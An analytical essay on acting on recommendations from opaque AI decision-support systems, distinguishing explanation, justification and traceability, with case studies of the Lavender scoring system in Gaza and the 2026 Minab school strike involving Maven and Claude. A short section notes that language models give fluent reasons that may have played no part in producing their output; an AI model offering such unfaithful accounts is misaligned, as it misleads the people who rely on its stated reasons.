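# Acting on recommendations from AI systems that cannot give their reasons: standards of justification and traceability

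## What it means to act without the system's reasons

A decision support system is software that analyses information or recommends an action while a human formally decides. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes route planners, shopping recommendations and tools that rank military targets in this category. Older systems follow rules that a programmer wrote. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer to the same input, and its user can see why. Many newer systems use machine learning to form their own rules from examples. They may give different outputs for similar inputs, and they are opaque, meaning that users cannot follow the steps from input to output. People want to act on an opaque system's recommendations because it may be accurate, but it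 is difficult to say what they need in place of its reasons.

An officer in a command post sees a recommendation of a kind that the ICRC gives as an example. The software is 85% confident that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank, rates it a threat and proposes long-range artillery. She approves the strike. If someone later asks her why, she can truthfully say that the system recommended it, but that only reports what happened before she acted. She cannot say which features of the image mattered, because nobody told her and perhaps nobody knows. She may still have other evidence to offer. Perhaps the tool had rarely mistaken a truck for a tank in trials on similar terrain, or a drone crew had separately seen a gun barrel. Neither fact explains how the software arrived at 85%. That figure is also not a track record unless somebody has checked how often outputs with that figure turn out to be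 right.

### Explanation, justification and traceability

Her predicament involves three things that discussions of AI often confuse. An explanation is an account of what caused the system to give this output. A justification is what makes it right or reasonable for a person to act on the output. Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards which data, system version, checks and people led to an action.

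Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, also separate explanation from justification. As Brandes (2026) summarizes their distinction in *Record Sufficiency*, an explanation describes how a decision came about, and a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. Muralidharan and Savulescu, however, use "algorithmic justifiability" to mean an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. In that sense, a system that outputs only a number has no justifiability. Under the definition above, the person who acts holds the grounds, and she may have collected all of them from outside the system.

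A person can be justified in acting on a recommendation without being able to explain it. Vincent Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) describes work on premature babies in intensive care. Researchers analysed continuous monitoring data and found patterns that appeared before any symptoms of potentially fatal conditions. A nurse who receives an alarm from such an analysis is justified in calling a doctor if she knows that the alarm often comes before illness and that an examination does little harm, even if she doesn't know which combination of readings set it off.

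In June 2015, an airstrike on a bomb factory in Al Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. Before the strike, a tool for estimating collateral damage had given a low figure. Holland Michel recounts that the model did not account for secondary explosions. This omission explains the low figure, but it also made the figure worthless for a building full of explosives in a densely populated area. A military official told the investigation that knowing what the target was should have made it unreasonable to assume the estimate was accurate.

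Traceability guarantees neither of the other two. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes the international software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between entities such as requirements, system elements and tests. A related definition also has each element establish "its reason for existing", but tracing an element to its reason does not show that the reason is good. Brandes makes the same distinction for individual decisions, whose records can be true and complete enough to use even when the decisions were wrong.

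Checking that a record exists in the right format achieves even less. Brandes took three invented records, produced 164 variants with one defect each, and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected only the variants that lacked a required field. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty. Because Brandes planted the defects, the result doesn't estimate how often real logs fail, but it does show that a seriously defective record can pass. Even a log that is filled in might not show that a decision was justified. The officer's log might contain the image, the software version, the score, the time and her name even if nobody should have ordered the strike.

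### Opacity

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys proposed that a process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know, at the time, everything in it that bears on knowledge of its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, redefined opacity in terms of justification, and Müller adopts their version. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if she "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps of the justification". She lacks access when a computer produces and discards steps faster than she can take them in, and she can't survey the steps when she has them all but could never finish checking them. Read strictly, the "and" requires both failures, but the surrounding argument suggests that one is enough.

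Durán and Formanek use "justification" to mean the chain of steps that supports a result, roughly as the lines of a proof support a theorem. This is narrower than the officer's grounds for firing. Whether a person can follow the steps depends on what she knows. A program that prints two words is not opaque to someone who knows the processor's circuits, because she can account for every step. Most scientific computation is too long for any human to survey, but Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can still be justified in believing its results if outside evidence, such as validation tests or a history of successes and failures, shows the process to be reliable. Durán later extended the argument from simulations to algorithms more broadly, and rejected the view that justification must come from exposing an algorithm's internal functions and variables.

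Opacity is relative to a person, so it can sometimes be removed simply by telling that person more. Müller describes "shallow opacity" with the example of a bank that tells an applicant only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out why and choose to explain. He calls opacity standard or "black box" when a system has learned patterns that its own programmers cannot account for, and uses "deep opacity" for cases in which no expert effort could remove it.

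Müller also considers what people want when they ask for an explanation. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her a credit card wants reasons that would justify the refusal, not only its causes, and she suspects that the real reasons may be unfair. A full printout of the calculation would describe the causes but would not tell her whether the bank had treated her properly. Müller therefore does not expect an AI system to explain its reasoning, but he does expect the people who use it to be able to explain the decisions they made with its help, so the burden falls back on the officer.

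### How a system can fail to give its reasons

Some systems output only a score, and the user cannot tell from it whether it came from a large neural network or a formula with four inputs. If it came from the formula, the reasons exist in a form that a person could read, and the user or her institution can demand them from whoever holds them.

An engineer could print out every numerical weight in a large neural network, but no one could work out from them why the network classified a particular vehicle as a tank. Combining systems adds to the difficulty. Holland Michel describes a chain in which one tool identifies a threat, another plans a response and a third selects the weapon. An early error affects every later step, and there are fewer people between steps to catch it.

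Language models, by contrast, give fluent reasons on request. They are already used in targeting. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir and running Anthropic's model Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The reasons a model states may be persuasive yet have played no part in producing its recommendation. Stated reasons are faithful if they match what produced the output, and only experiments can show how often they do.

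Courts faced this problem in human institutions long before AI raised it. In 2020, as Brandes recounts, the US Supreme Court held that judges must review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. For the officer, unfaithful reasons are arguably worse than none, because with a bare score she can at least see that the reasons are missing.

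### Who may ask for an account

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, whom Brandes quotes, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. Someone who acts on an opaque recommendation may have to answer to any of at least four forums, and an account that satisfies one may be useless to another.

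The person deciding must be satisfied that a recommendation is sound before she acts on it, and she may have only seconds. She needs to know how the system performs on cases like the one in front of her and where it tends to fail. How the network computes its score matters less to her than whether the current road and weather resemble the conditions of the trials. The ICRC adds that she should be able to check an output against another source of information, have time to deliberate, and be free in practice to disregard what the system proposes.

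The institution that authorised the system is responsible for choices made months earlier: which system to buy, what evidence of testing to accept, which uses to permit and how to train the staff. To justify those choices, it needs test results, a statement of the system's limits and a way of noticing when conditions change. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) draw attention to the often overlooked integrators, who fit a system into an existing organisation and mediate between its developers and its users. They observe that when something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or a user error. Nobody is then held responsible for a failure in between, such as never teaching a commander to read the display. They also list NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence, one of which is "explainability and traceability". Because this principle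 combines the two, an institution with excellent logs can easily believe that it has met the demand for explainability as well.

The person affected by a decision is usually absent when it is made. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes that the decision maker and the affected person may differ on what makes a justification useful. The affected person may benefit most from information other than an explanation, such as how uncertain the model was about the case, an example given in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026). The paper also distinguishes information that suffices to trigger a review from information that suffices to overturn the decision.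 An applicant who learns that the system was barely confident may have enough to trigger a review but far too little to overturn the decision. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. That wording, which Brandes quotes, concerns the decision more than the workings of the system.

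An investigator who later examines an action needs evidence from the time it was taken. On Brandes's account, a sufficient record lets a reader explain the decision, see what it may and may not be relied on for, re-derive it or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it. A machine learning system may give a different answer when it is run again, in which case the investigator can establish what the officer saw only if somebody saved the output. The investigator also has reason to distrust a log that only the investigated party wrote, because nobody can prove from such a log alone that it is complete.

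### The human in the loop

Officials often answer worries about opaque systems by pointing to the human who decides. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Having a human decide means that someone can refuse a recommendation and be questioned about the decision, and people who expect to answer for errors are probably better at spotting them. But it doesn't show that the person had grounds for approving the recommendation.

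A person acting on a system's recommendation may have little basis for judging it. Holland Michel argues that when one system merges many analyses into a single proposal, the human decision shrinks to whether to trust the system. Some critics compare this to pressing an "I-believe button". After a long run of correct outputs, operators tend to dismiss the possibility that the next one is wrong, even when they know the error rate. They also pay less attention to uncertainty when an output matches what they expected.

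More information does not always prevent mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, a civilian airliner, after misreading what their air defence system showed. The crew of another ship with the same system judged the aircraft not to be hostile, and both crews had access to transponder data that identified it as civilian. Investigators and scholars attribute part of the failure to stress and overload. Speed makes such conditions more common. Holland Michel cites some estimates that software could cut target search and analysis from hours to minutes, and other steps from minutes to seconds. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that targeting may already outpace the people who are supposed to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

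A good track record does not fully answer the worry either. Holland Michel imagines a series of strikes, all made on a system's recommendation, that harm no civilians. Nobody in the chain of command understands the system, and everyone trusts it only because of its performance. He argues that this record cannot by itself prove that the humans met their legal obligations. Durán and Formanek would count the same record towards justifying belief in the system's results. The two positions are compatible only because believing and firing require different grounds. Past accuracy can make it reasonable for the officer to believe that the vehicle is a tank, but it cannot establish who else is on the road this afternoon or whether destroying the tank is worth the harm to them.

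## Lavender: acting on a score in Gaza

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used to look for members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. According to the investigation, Lavender gave each person a score, and officers approved air strikes on people with high scores while knowing almost nothing else about them. The Israeli military denies this.

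### What the officers described

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked about 37,000 people early in the war. Fortune (2024) repeated the figures a day later but could not verify the sources.

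The officers said the army had at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen names by hand and found that about 90% of them were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Officers did not have to find out why the system had marked someone, or look at the raw intelligence behind the score. In a passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, one officer says he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was male. The military wings of both groups have no women, so a woman's name meant a mistake. This check could not distinguish a militant from his brother, or from a policeman with the same name.

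The Guardian published interviews with the same officers. One said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Another trusted the system more than a grieving colleague, because everyone there had lost people on 7 October and "the machine did it coldly". The officers said that before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off, but that once the war began, their superiors shouted at them for more targets.

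Another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a marked man came home, often to his family. A mistaken score could therefore lead to the deaths of many people besides the man it described.

### The military's own account

The Israeli military says that Lavender is "a general-purpose database" for organising and cross-referencing existing intelligence about operatives in Gaza. In a statement first published in June 2024, the IDF (2024) said that being listed in the database is not enough to identify a person as someone the army may attack. Its standing procedure requires a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. After an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm, an operational commander, who is never the analyst, decides whether to strike.

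An unnamed military source gave a fuller version in October 2026, in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. He listed five stages: intelligence, planning, legal review, the commander's authorisation and a further assessment if new information arrives in real time. He said that legal advisers review both the intelligence and the plan, and that the anonymous officers typically knew only the first stage.

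These accounts conflict less directly than they appear to. The military mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did, so a good procedure does not refute testimony that people ignored it. The officers' testimony also does not show what a lawyer or commander later did with a target. More stages of approval would catch a wrong identification only if someone at one of them went back to the evidence, and they would add little if each reviewer assumed that an earlier one had done so.

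### Evidence since 2024

In December 2024 a second newspaper, the Washington Post, reported on the score. Three people familiar with the systems told it that Lavender estimated each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group. According to the Jerusalem Post, which relayed the report, things that could raise the score included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changing address or phone number, and appearing by name in Hamas files. The military told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", according to the version in the NZ Herald.

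In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) discuss a paper they wrote on Lavender and the law. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, says the system uses positive-unlabelled learning. Its developers start with a small group of confirmed militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, and the software then scores each unlabelled person by how closely their data resembles that of the confirmed group. Someone must then choose the score above which a person counts as a suspect. Woodcock and Rehak rely on journalists' anonymous sources, though they also consider the reported design technically plausible.

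Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst at RUSI, a British defence institute, judged that the military's use of AI had done more for speed than for accuracy. However, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also warned that outsiders could not fully test the reports without access to the systems.

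The argument revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor showed their documentary *NAZA* at the Venice Film Festival. One anonymous witness in it says that Lavender had a 15% margin of error and attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* faults the film for offering no second source for such claims and for rarely stating witnesses' roles. The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026) reports Abraham's reply that editors at the Guardian, which produced the film, had access to the raw material and that the witnesses' identities had been checked. The Guardian also replied that the witnesses included people involved in final authorisation, which The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*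 reports and disputes.

On 1 October 2026 the military published a ten-page rebuttal. According to Fabian in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, it repeated that Lavender is not a database of targets approved for attack, and said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike". The second statement does not address the main allegation. In 2024 the officers described people who approved Lavender's output without examining it, not software that acted alone.

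The dispute still rests on anonymous testimony and the military's own statements. Records could settle much of it if they showed which files an analyst opened before approving a name, and for how long. But records would help only if officers had entered the results honestly. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* (TRT Haber, 2026) relays a later +972 investigation, which found that the army listed as a terrorist everyone it killed on the system's recommendation. TRT is a Turkish state broadcaster and a partisan source. If the finding is right, nobody could work out the system's error rate from its results, because each mistake would appear in the files as a success. The military says it does assess the aftermath of strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

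### What "90% accurate" leaves undefined

If 90% of the 37,000 marked people were affiliated with Hamas, about 33,300 marks were right and about 3,700 were wrong. This calculation requires 90% to be the share of marked people who were affiliated, which is what the check the officers described, on a sample of marked names, measures. A system that found 90% of all militants could still mark mostly civilians, because militants are a small minority of the population.

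Even a well-run sample leaves a margin of error. If staff checked 300 names without making a mistake and found that 90% had been marked correctly, the number of wrong marks among the 37,000 could still be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The figures in *NAZA*, an error rate of 15% among 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers, would give a larger number, between 9,000 and 10,500, although a phone number is not a person and the witness did not say what counted as an error.

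A more serious problem is that the staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed clerks and police as well as fighters. They could therefore have counted the system as correct when it marked a clerk, even if the clerk was a civilian whom the army may not attack. The officers also said that the developers had included civil defence workers in the system's training examples. If the checkers used the same broad label, they would have counted a marked rescue worker as correct too, and 3,700 would be too low an estimate of the civilians on the list.

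The threshold also affects how reliable a mark is. One of the Guardian's sources said that 37,000 was a peak and that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. Rehak says that the military lowered the threshold on days when aircraft were ready and it had run out of targets. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 20,000 people with the highest scores include 1,000 mistakes, so 95% of the marks are right. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 2,700 are mistakes. The whole list is still 90% right, but only 84% of the added marks are. An officer would therefore be wrong to assume that a man just above the threshold had a 90% chance of being a militant.

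Conditions also changed after the check. War displaced most of Gaza's population, and people who flee change address and often change phones, both of which reportedly raised a score. Civilians may have come to resemble militants more closely in the data as the war went on. If so, a check from October 2023 would be weak evidence about a man marked in December.

### What the law requires before an attack

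The main written rules on attacks in the law of armed conflict are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Nothing in that law mentions scores or accuracy rates. Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish between civilians and combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about when members of armed groups may be attacked. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a member may be attacked for as long as his continuous function is to fight, while some states regard membership of the group's military wing as enough. On either view, a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is a civilian.

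Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Many states understand "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A headquarters choosing among names on a list can check much more than a platoon under fire. Those who plan or decide on the attack must also cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

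If verification leaves doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 says the attacker must consider them one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for buildings normally used by civilians, such as homes and schools, which is relevant to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Read literally, the rule for persons would forbid almost any attack on someone out of uniform, because some doubt nearly always remains. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

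Courts have judged commanders by what they could reasonably have believed. In the Hostages case of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic. While retreating through northern Norway in 1944, he had ordered the destruction of homes and other buildings because he expected Soviet forces to pursue his troops. The tribunal saw no military need for the destruction in hindsight, but it acquitted him on that charge because it judged the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". A mistaken judgement was not criminal if he had first considered "all the factors and existing possibilities".

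The Rendulic ruling concerned the destruction of property and relied heavily on what the general honestly believed. Later tribunals made the test more objective. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's bombing of Serbia proposed weighing civilian harm against military advantage as a "reasonable military commander" would. In 2003 the tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that sniped at and shelled civilians in Sarajevo. It held that a person may be attacked only if it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and on the information available to him, that the person is a combatant. It assessed proportionality from the standpoint of a reasonably well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available".

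Galić was a criminal trial, in which the prosecution had to prove that no reasonable person could have taken the victims for combatants. A commander could be acquitted under that test and still have failed to do everything feasible to verify a target. Her state would be responsible for that failure even if no court could punish her.

Israel has never joined the Protocol, and the United States signed it but has not ratified it. Both are still bound by customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes distinction, proportionality and the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. The presumption of civilian status is less firmly established. The US Defense Department long denied that customary law included it, but its manual, revised in 2023, now requires commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available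 information indicates otherwise. Israel's Supreme Court went further in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings. It required thoroughly verified information about a suspect's identity and activity, a heavy burden of proof on the attacking army, and an independent investigation after such an attack. If the officers' account is true, it describes a breach of standards set by Israel's own court.

### Whether a score can support the belief

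If Lavender had none of the defects above, its 90% accuracy rate would hold for fighters rather than for anyone affiliated with Hamas, it would hold near the threshold, and someone would have confirmed it last week. An officer who saw a man's name on the list would then have good reason to believe that he was a fighter. Commanders have ordered attacks on the word of informants whose record was surely worse, and it would be odd to call the officer's belief unreasonable only because a computer supplied the evidence.

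But she would also know that approving the whole list meant approving attacks on about 3,700 people who were not fighters. For any one of them, the legal question is whether she could feasibly learn more. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to open a man's file, see what raised his score and compare it with another source. The whole list would take 18,500 hours, so 100 analysts working ten hours a day would finish in under three weeks. The actual staffing and time per file are unknown, and analysts had other work to do. Still, a 20-second check looks very far short of everything feasible, particularly when the army planned to attack the man at home at a time it chose. The army was hurrying because of the demand for more targets, not because of anything the man was about to do.

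Woodcock and Rehak conclude from the reported review times that the military clearly did not meet its duty to verify. If the reports are accurate, that conclusion seems right. Rehak also argues that the scores never provided a material basis for the strikes, because the threshold moved with the supply of aircraft. This seems too strong, since lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker but does not change the evidence against those already above it.

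In a 2024 statement, the Israeli military ruled out using tools such as Lavender as the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". The military and its critics agree on this point of law but dispute what officers did. The Conversation quotes both the military's assurance that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" and an intelligence source's remark that human review of every target was "not feasible at all". If the source meant that the army had more names than its analysts could review, the lawful response was to attack fewer people. Article 57 excuses an attacker from checks that are impossible, but a shortage of analysts is a poor excuse when the army created it by enlarging its own list.

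### Pressure on the reasonable commander

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that decision support systems endanger the reasonable-commander standard even when a human formally decides. Her main concern is proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. The standard requires the decision that a trained and competent commander would make in good faith in the same situation. The commander must weigh unlike things against each other, interpret ambiguous information and notice when circumstances change. Dorsey holds that no calculation can replace this judgement, and that it is meant to be difficult because lives depend on it.

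Some militaries use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without going to a higher authority. Abraham's sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per strike on a junior operative in the early weeks of the war. The military denies that its directives ever granted automatic authorisation at a fixed number. Dorsey fears that officers come to treat the cutoff as a test of whether a strike is acceptable, when it was only meant to settle who must approve it. This trend began before AI, but she fears that software which produces estimates quickly and in bulk will strengthen it.

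An estimate of 15 civilian deaths for one junior operative assumes that the target is an operative. If he is a civilian, the strike kills 16 civilians for no military advantage, and no cutoff could make that proportionate. The estimate should reflect the uncertainty in the score, but an officer who receives the target as already settled can easily overlook that uncertainty.

Dorsey also warns that the person deciding may trust the system's output too much (automation bias) or keep her own estimate close to the first figure she saw, even when later information points elsewhere (anchoring). A commander who rarely makes the assessment herself may gradually lose the skill. The standard itself could also weaken, because it compares a commander with her competent peers. If most of them come to approve a score after a glance, a court that looked to their practice might find the glance reasonable.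 The law can avoid this only if "reasonable" means what commanders ought to do, rather than what they usually do.

The opposing view is that the form in which information reaches a commander does not matter legally. The British declaration of 1998 refers to information "from all sources" that is reasonably available, and the Hostages judgment protects a commander who decides sensibly on the information she has. Commanders constantly act on summaries. A general may order an attack after reading one line of an intelligence report, without meeting the informant or hearing the intercepted call, and nobody thinks this alone makes the attack unlawful. Supporters can add that software may bring together facts a tired analyst would miss, and that refusing to use it could lead to civilian deaths. Dorsey herself accepts that such tools can sometimes help to protect civilians.

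This view is right that the law contains no special rule against numbers, but a bare score is still less useful than a one-line report, because an officer has to know what to verify. Two men might both score 85, one because a captured Hamas file names him, and the other because he recently changed his phone and belongs to a WhatsApp group that includes a known militant. For the first, the officer should ask whether the file is current and whether another man has the same name. For the second, she should ask who owned the phone before and whether the group is only a list of neighbours looking for water. The general can send his one-line report back with questions like these. An officer who sees only the number 85 does not know which questions to ask, and 20 seconds would not be enough to get an answer.

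## The Minab school strike: tracing a target back to its evidence

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, and American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Unlike the officers who approved Lavender's targets, who reportedly had a score without the evidence behind it, the American staff who approved this target apparently had a reason that anyone could read. A military database listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The entry was years out of date, but the staff could not have known that from its wording.

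### Who fired, and how many died

The United States at first denied having struck the area, and President Trump claimed without evidence that Iran had done it. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) recounts that NPR later confirmed a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, writes that the missile was a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in that war. Iran is not known to have any Tomahawks, as Anzalone (2026) points out in *UN Report*, though Trump suggested that it did. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed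 experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The death tolls differ, and there has been no final count. On 9 April Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and the UN investigators used his figures, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. Shalev lists the prosecutor's dead as 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which makes 155. The Iranian Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* also lists the unborn child of one of the teachers, which would explain the missing death. Shalev reports another count of 157, with 123 children. That is one more death but three more children, so the two counts must also differ over who was a child or who belongs on the list. Iranian state media gave 168, and some American writers at least 175.

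### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Walls and separate entrances later divided it from the compound, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. Some of these changes were almost a decade old by the time of the strike, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which follows Bloomberg's reconstruction of the Pentagon investigation.

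In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note never reached commanders because the analyst had used a digital tool with no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

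The weakness was old. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. During the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

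The New York Times reported that the imagery for the Minab target was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, when some of the changes had been visible for two or three years, so it may already have shown a wall or a playground. Newer imagery would have helped, but someone would still have had to check whether the building matched its database entry.

Under American doctrine, target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has established publicly whether it vetted this one.

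Most of this account comes from unnamed officials. The Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and Bloomberg all report that the data was old, but they may have shared some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

### Maven and the pace of the first day

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone footage with machine learning. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence, presents them to planners, and proposes targets. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an American army corps with Maven could use about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff costs less and can act faster, but it leaves fewer people who might know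 that a building has changed.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody has published how many of the suggested targets were struck, or whether Claude suggested the school.

A thousand strikes in a day average one every 86 seconds, but people could spend longer than that on each target because many targets had been in preparation long before the war and many people worked on them at once. Fifty officers working ten hours each could have given every target half an hour. The officials who described the unpublished Pentagon review to Bloomberg said that Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time available to finalise targets. That may explain why nobody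 caught the error in February, but it cannot explain why nobody had corrected the entry for seven years.

The same officials said that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Both statements may be true. If they are, the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. It would be one only if something was checking the data for problems, and the company did not consider that its software's job.

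Palantir has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a source told Bloomberg. By November, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), the company had made civilian protection a focus of its sales pitch. How well such a tool works will depend on what it can compare. If it reads only the official database, and every entry there calls a school a naval facility, it will find no inconsistency. Some targeting experts would rather have software check each target against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This check would be independent because an error in the military's files would not carry over into a public map.

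*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison fits the speed and the misplaced trust, but the reporting does not establish that any system decided on the strike by itself. Cooper has said that humans kept the final decision on what to attack and when.

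### What the UN mission found, and the American reply

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran, made up of three independent experts led by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, published report A/HRC/63/61, which the UN Human Rights Council scheduled for debate on 21 September. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed war crimes by launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd, where 22 people died. Centcom denies striking Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report is not binding, though prosecutors could use it later.

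The mission concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school building itself, so neither a stray missile nor a near miss on the IRGC compound next door could explain the damage. It found no sign of military use of the school. It noted that civil society organisations thought the most likely cause was failed verification and outdated intelligence. That is an inference from outside the Pentagon, and the mission had little chance to test it because, Shalev reports, it wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

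Accounts differ on the evidence behind the strike. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately. The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg instead describe an old database entry for a building. Both could be true if someone placed the commander at what the database called a naval facility, but they would require different checks. An officer should ask who saw the commander and when, and should check the entry against a recent photograph. A record of the grounds for approving the strike would show which account is right.

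The mission also held that the failure went beyond negligence, and that the United States had directed the strike "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This is the hardest part of its case to establish, because recklessness requires somebody to know of a risk and take it anyway. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed but did not order a strike, and the person who approved the strike may never have heard of the note. Outsiders can argue that anyone who attacks a building in a town based on a seven-year-old picture must know of the risk, but that assumes the approver knew the picture's age.

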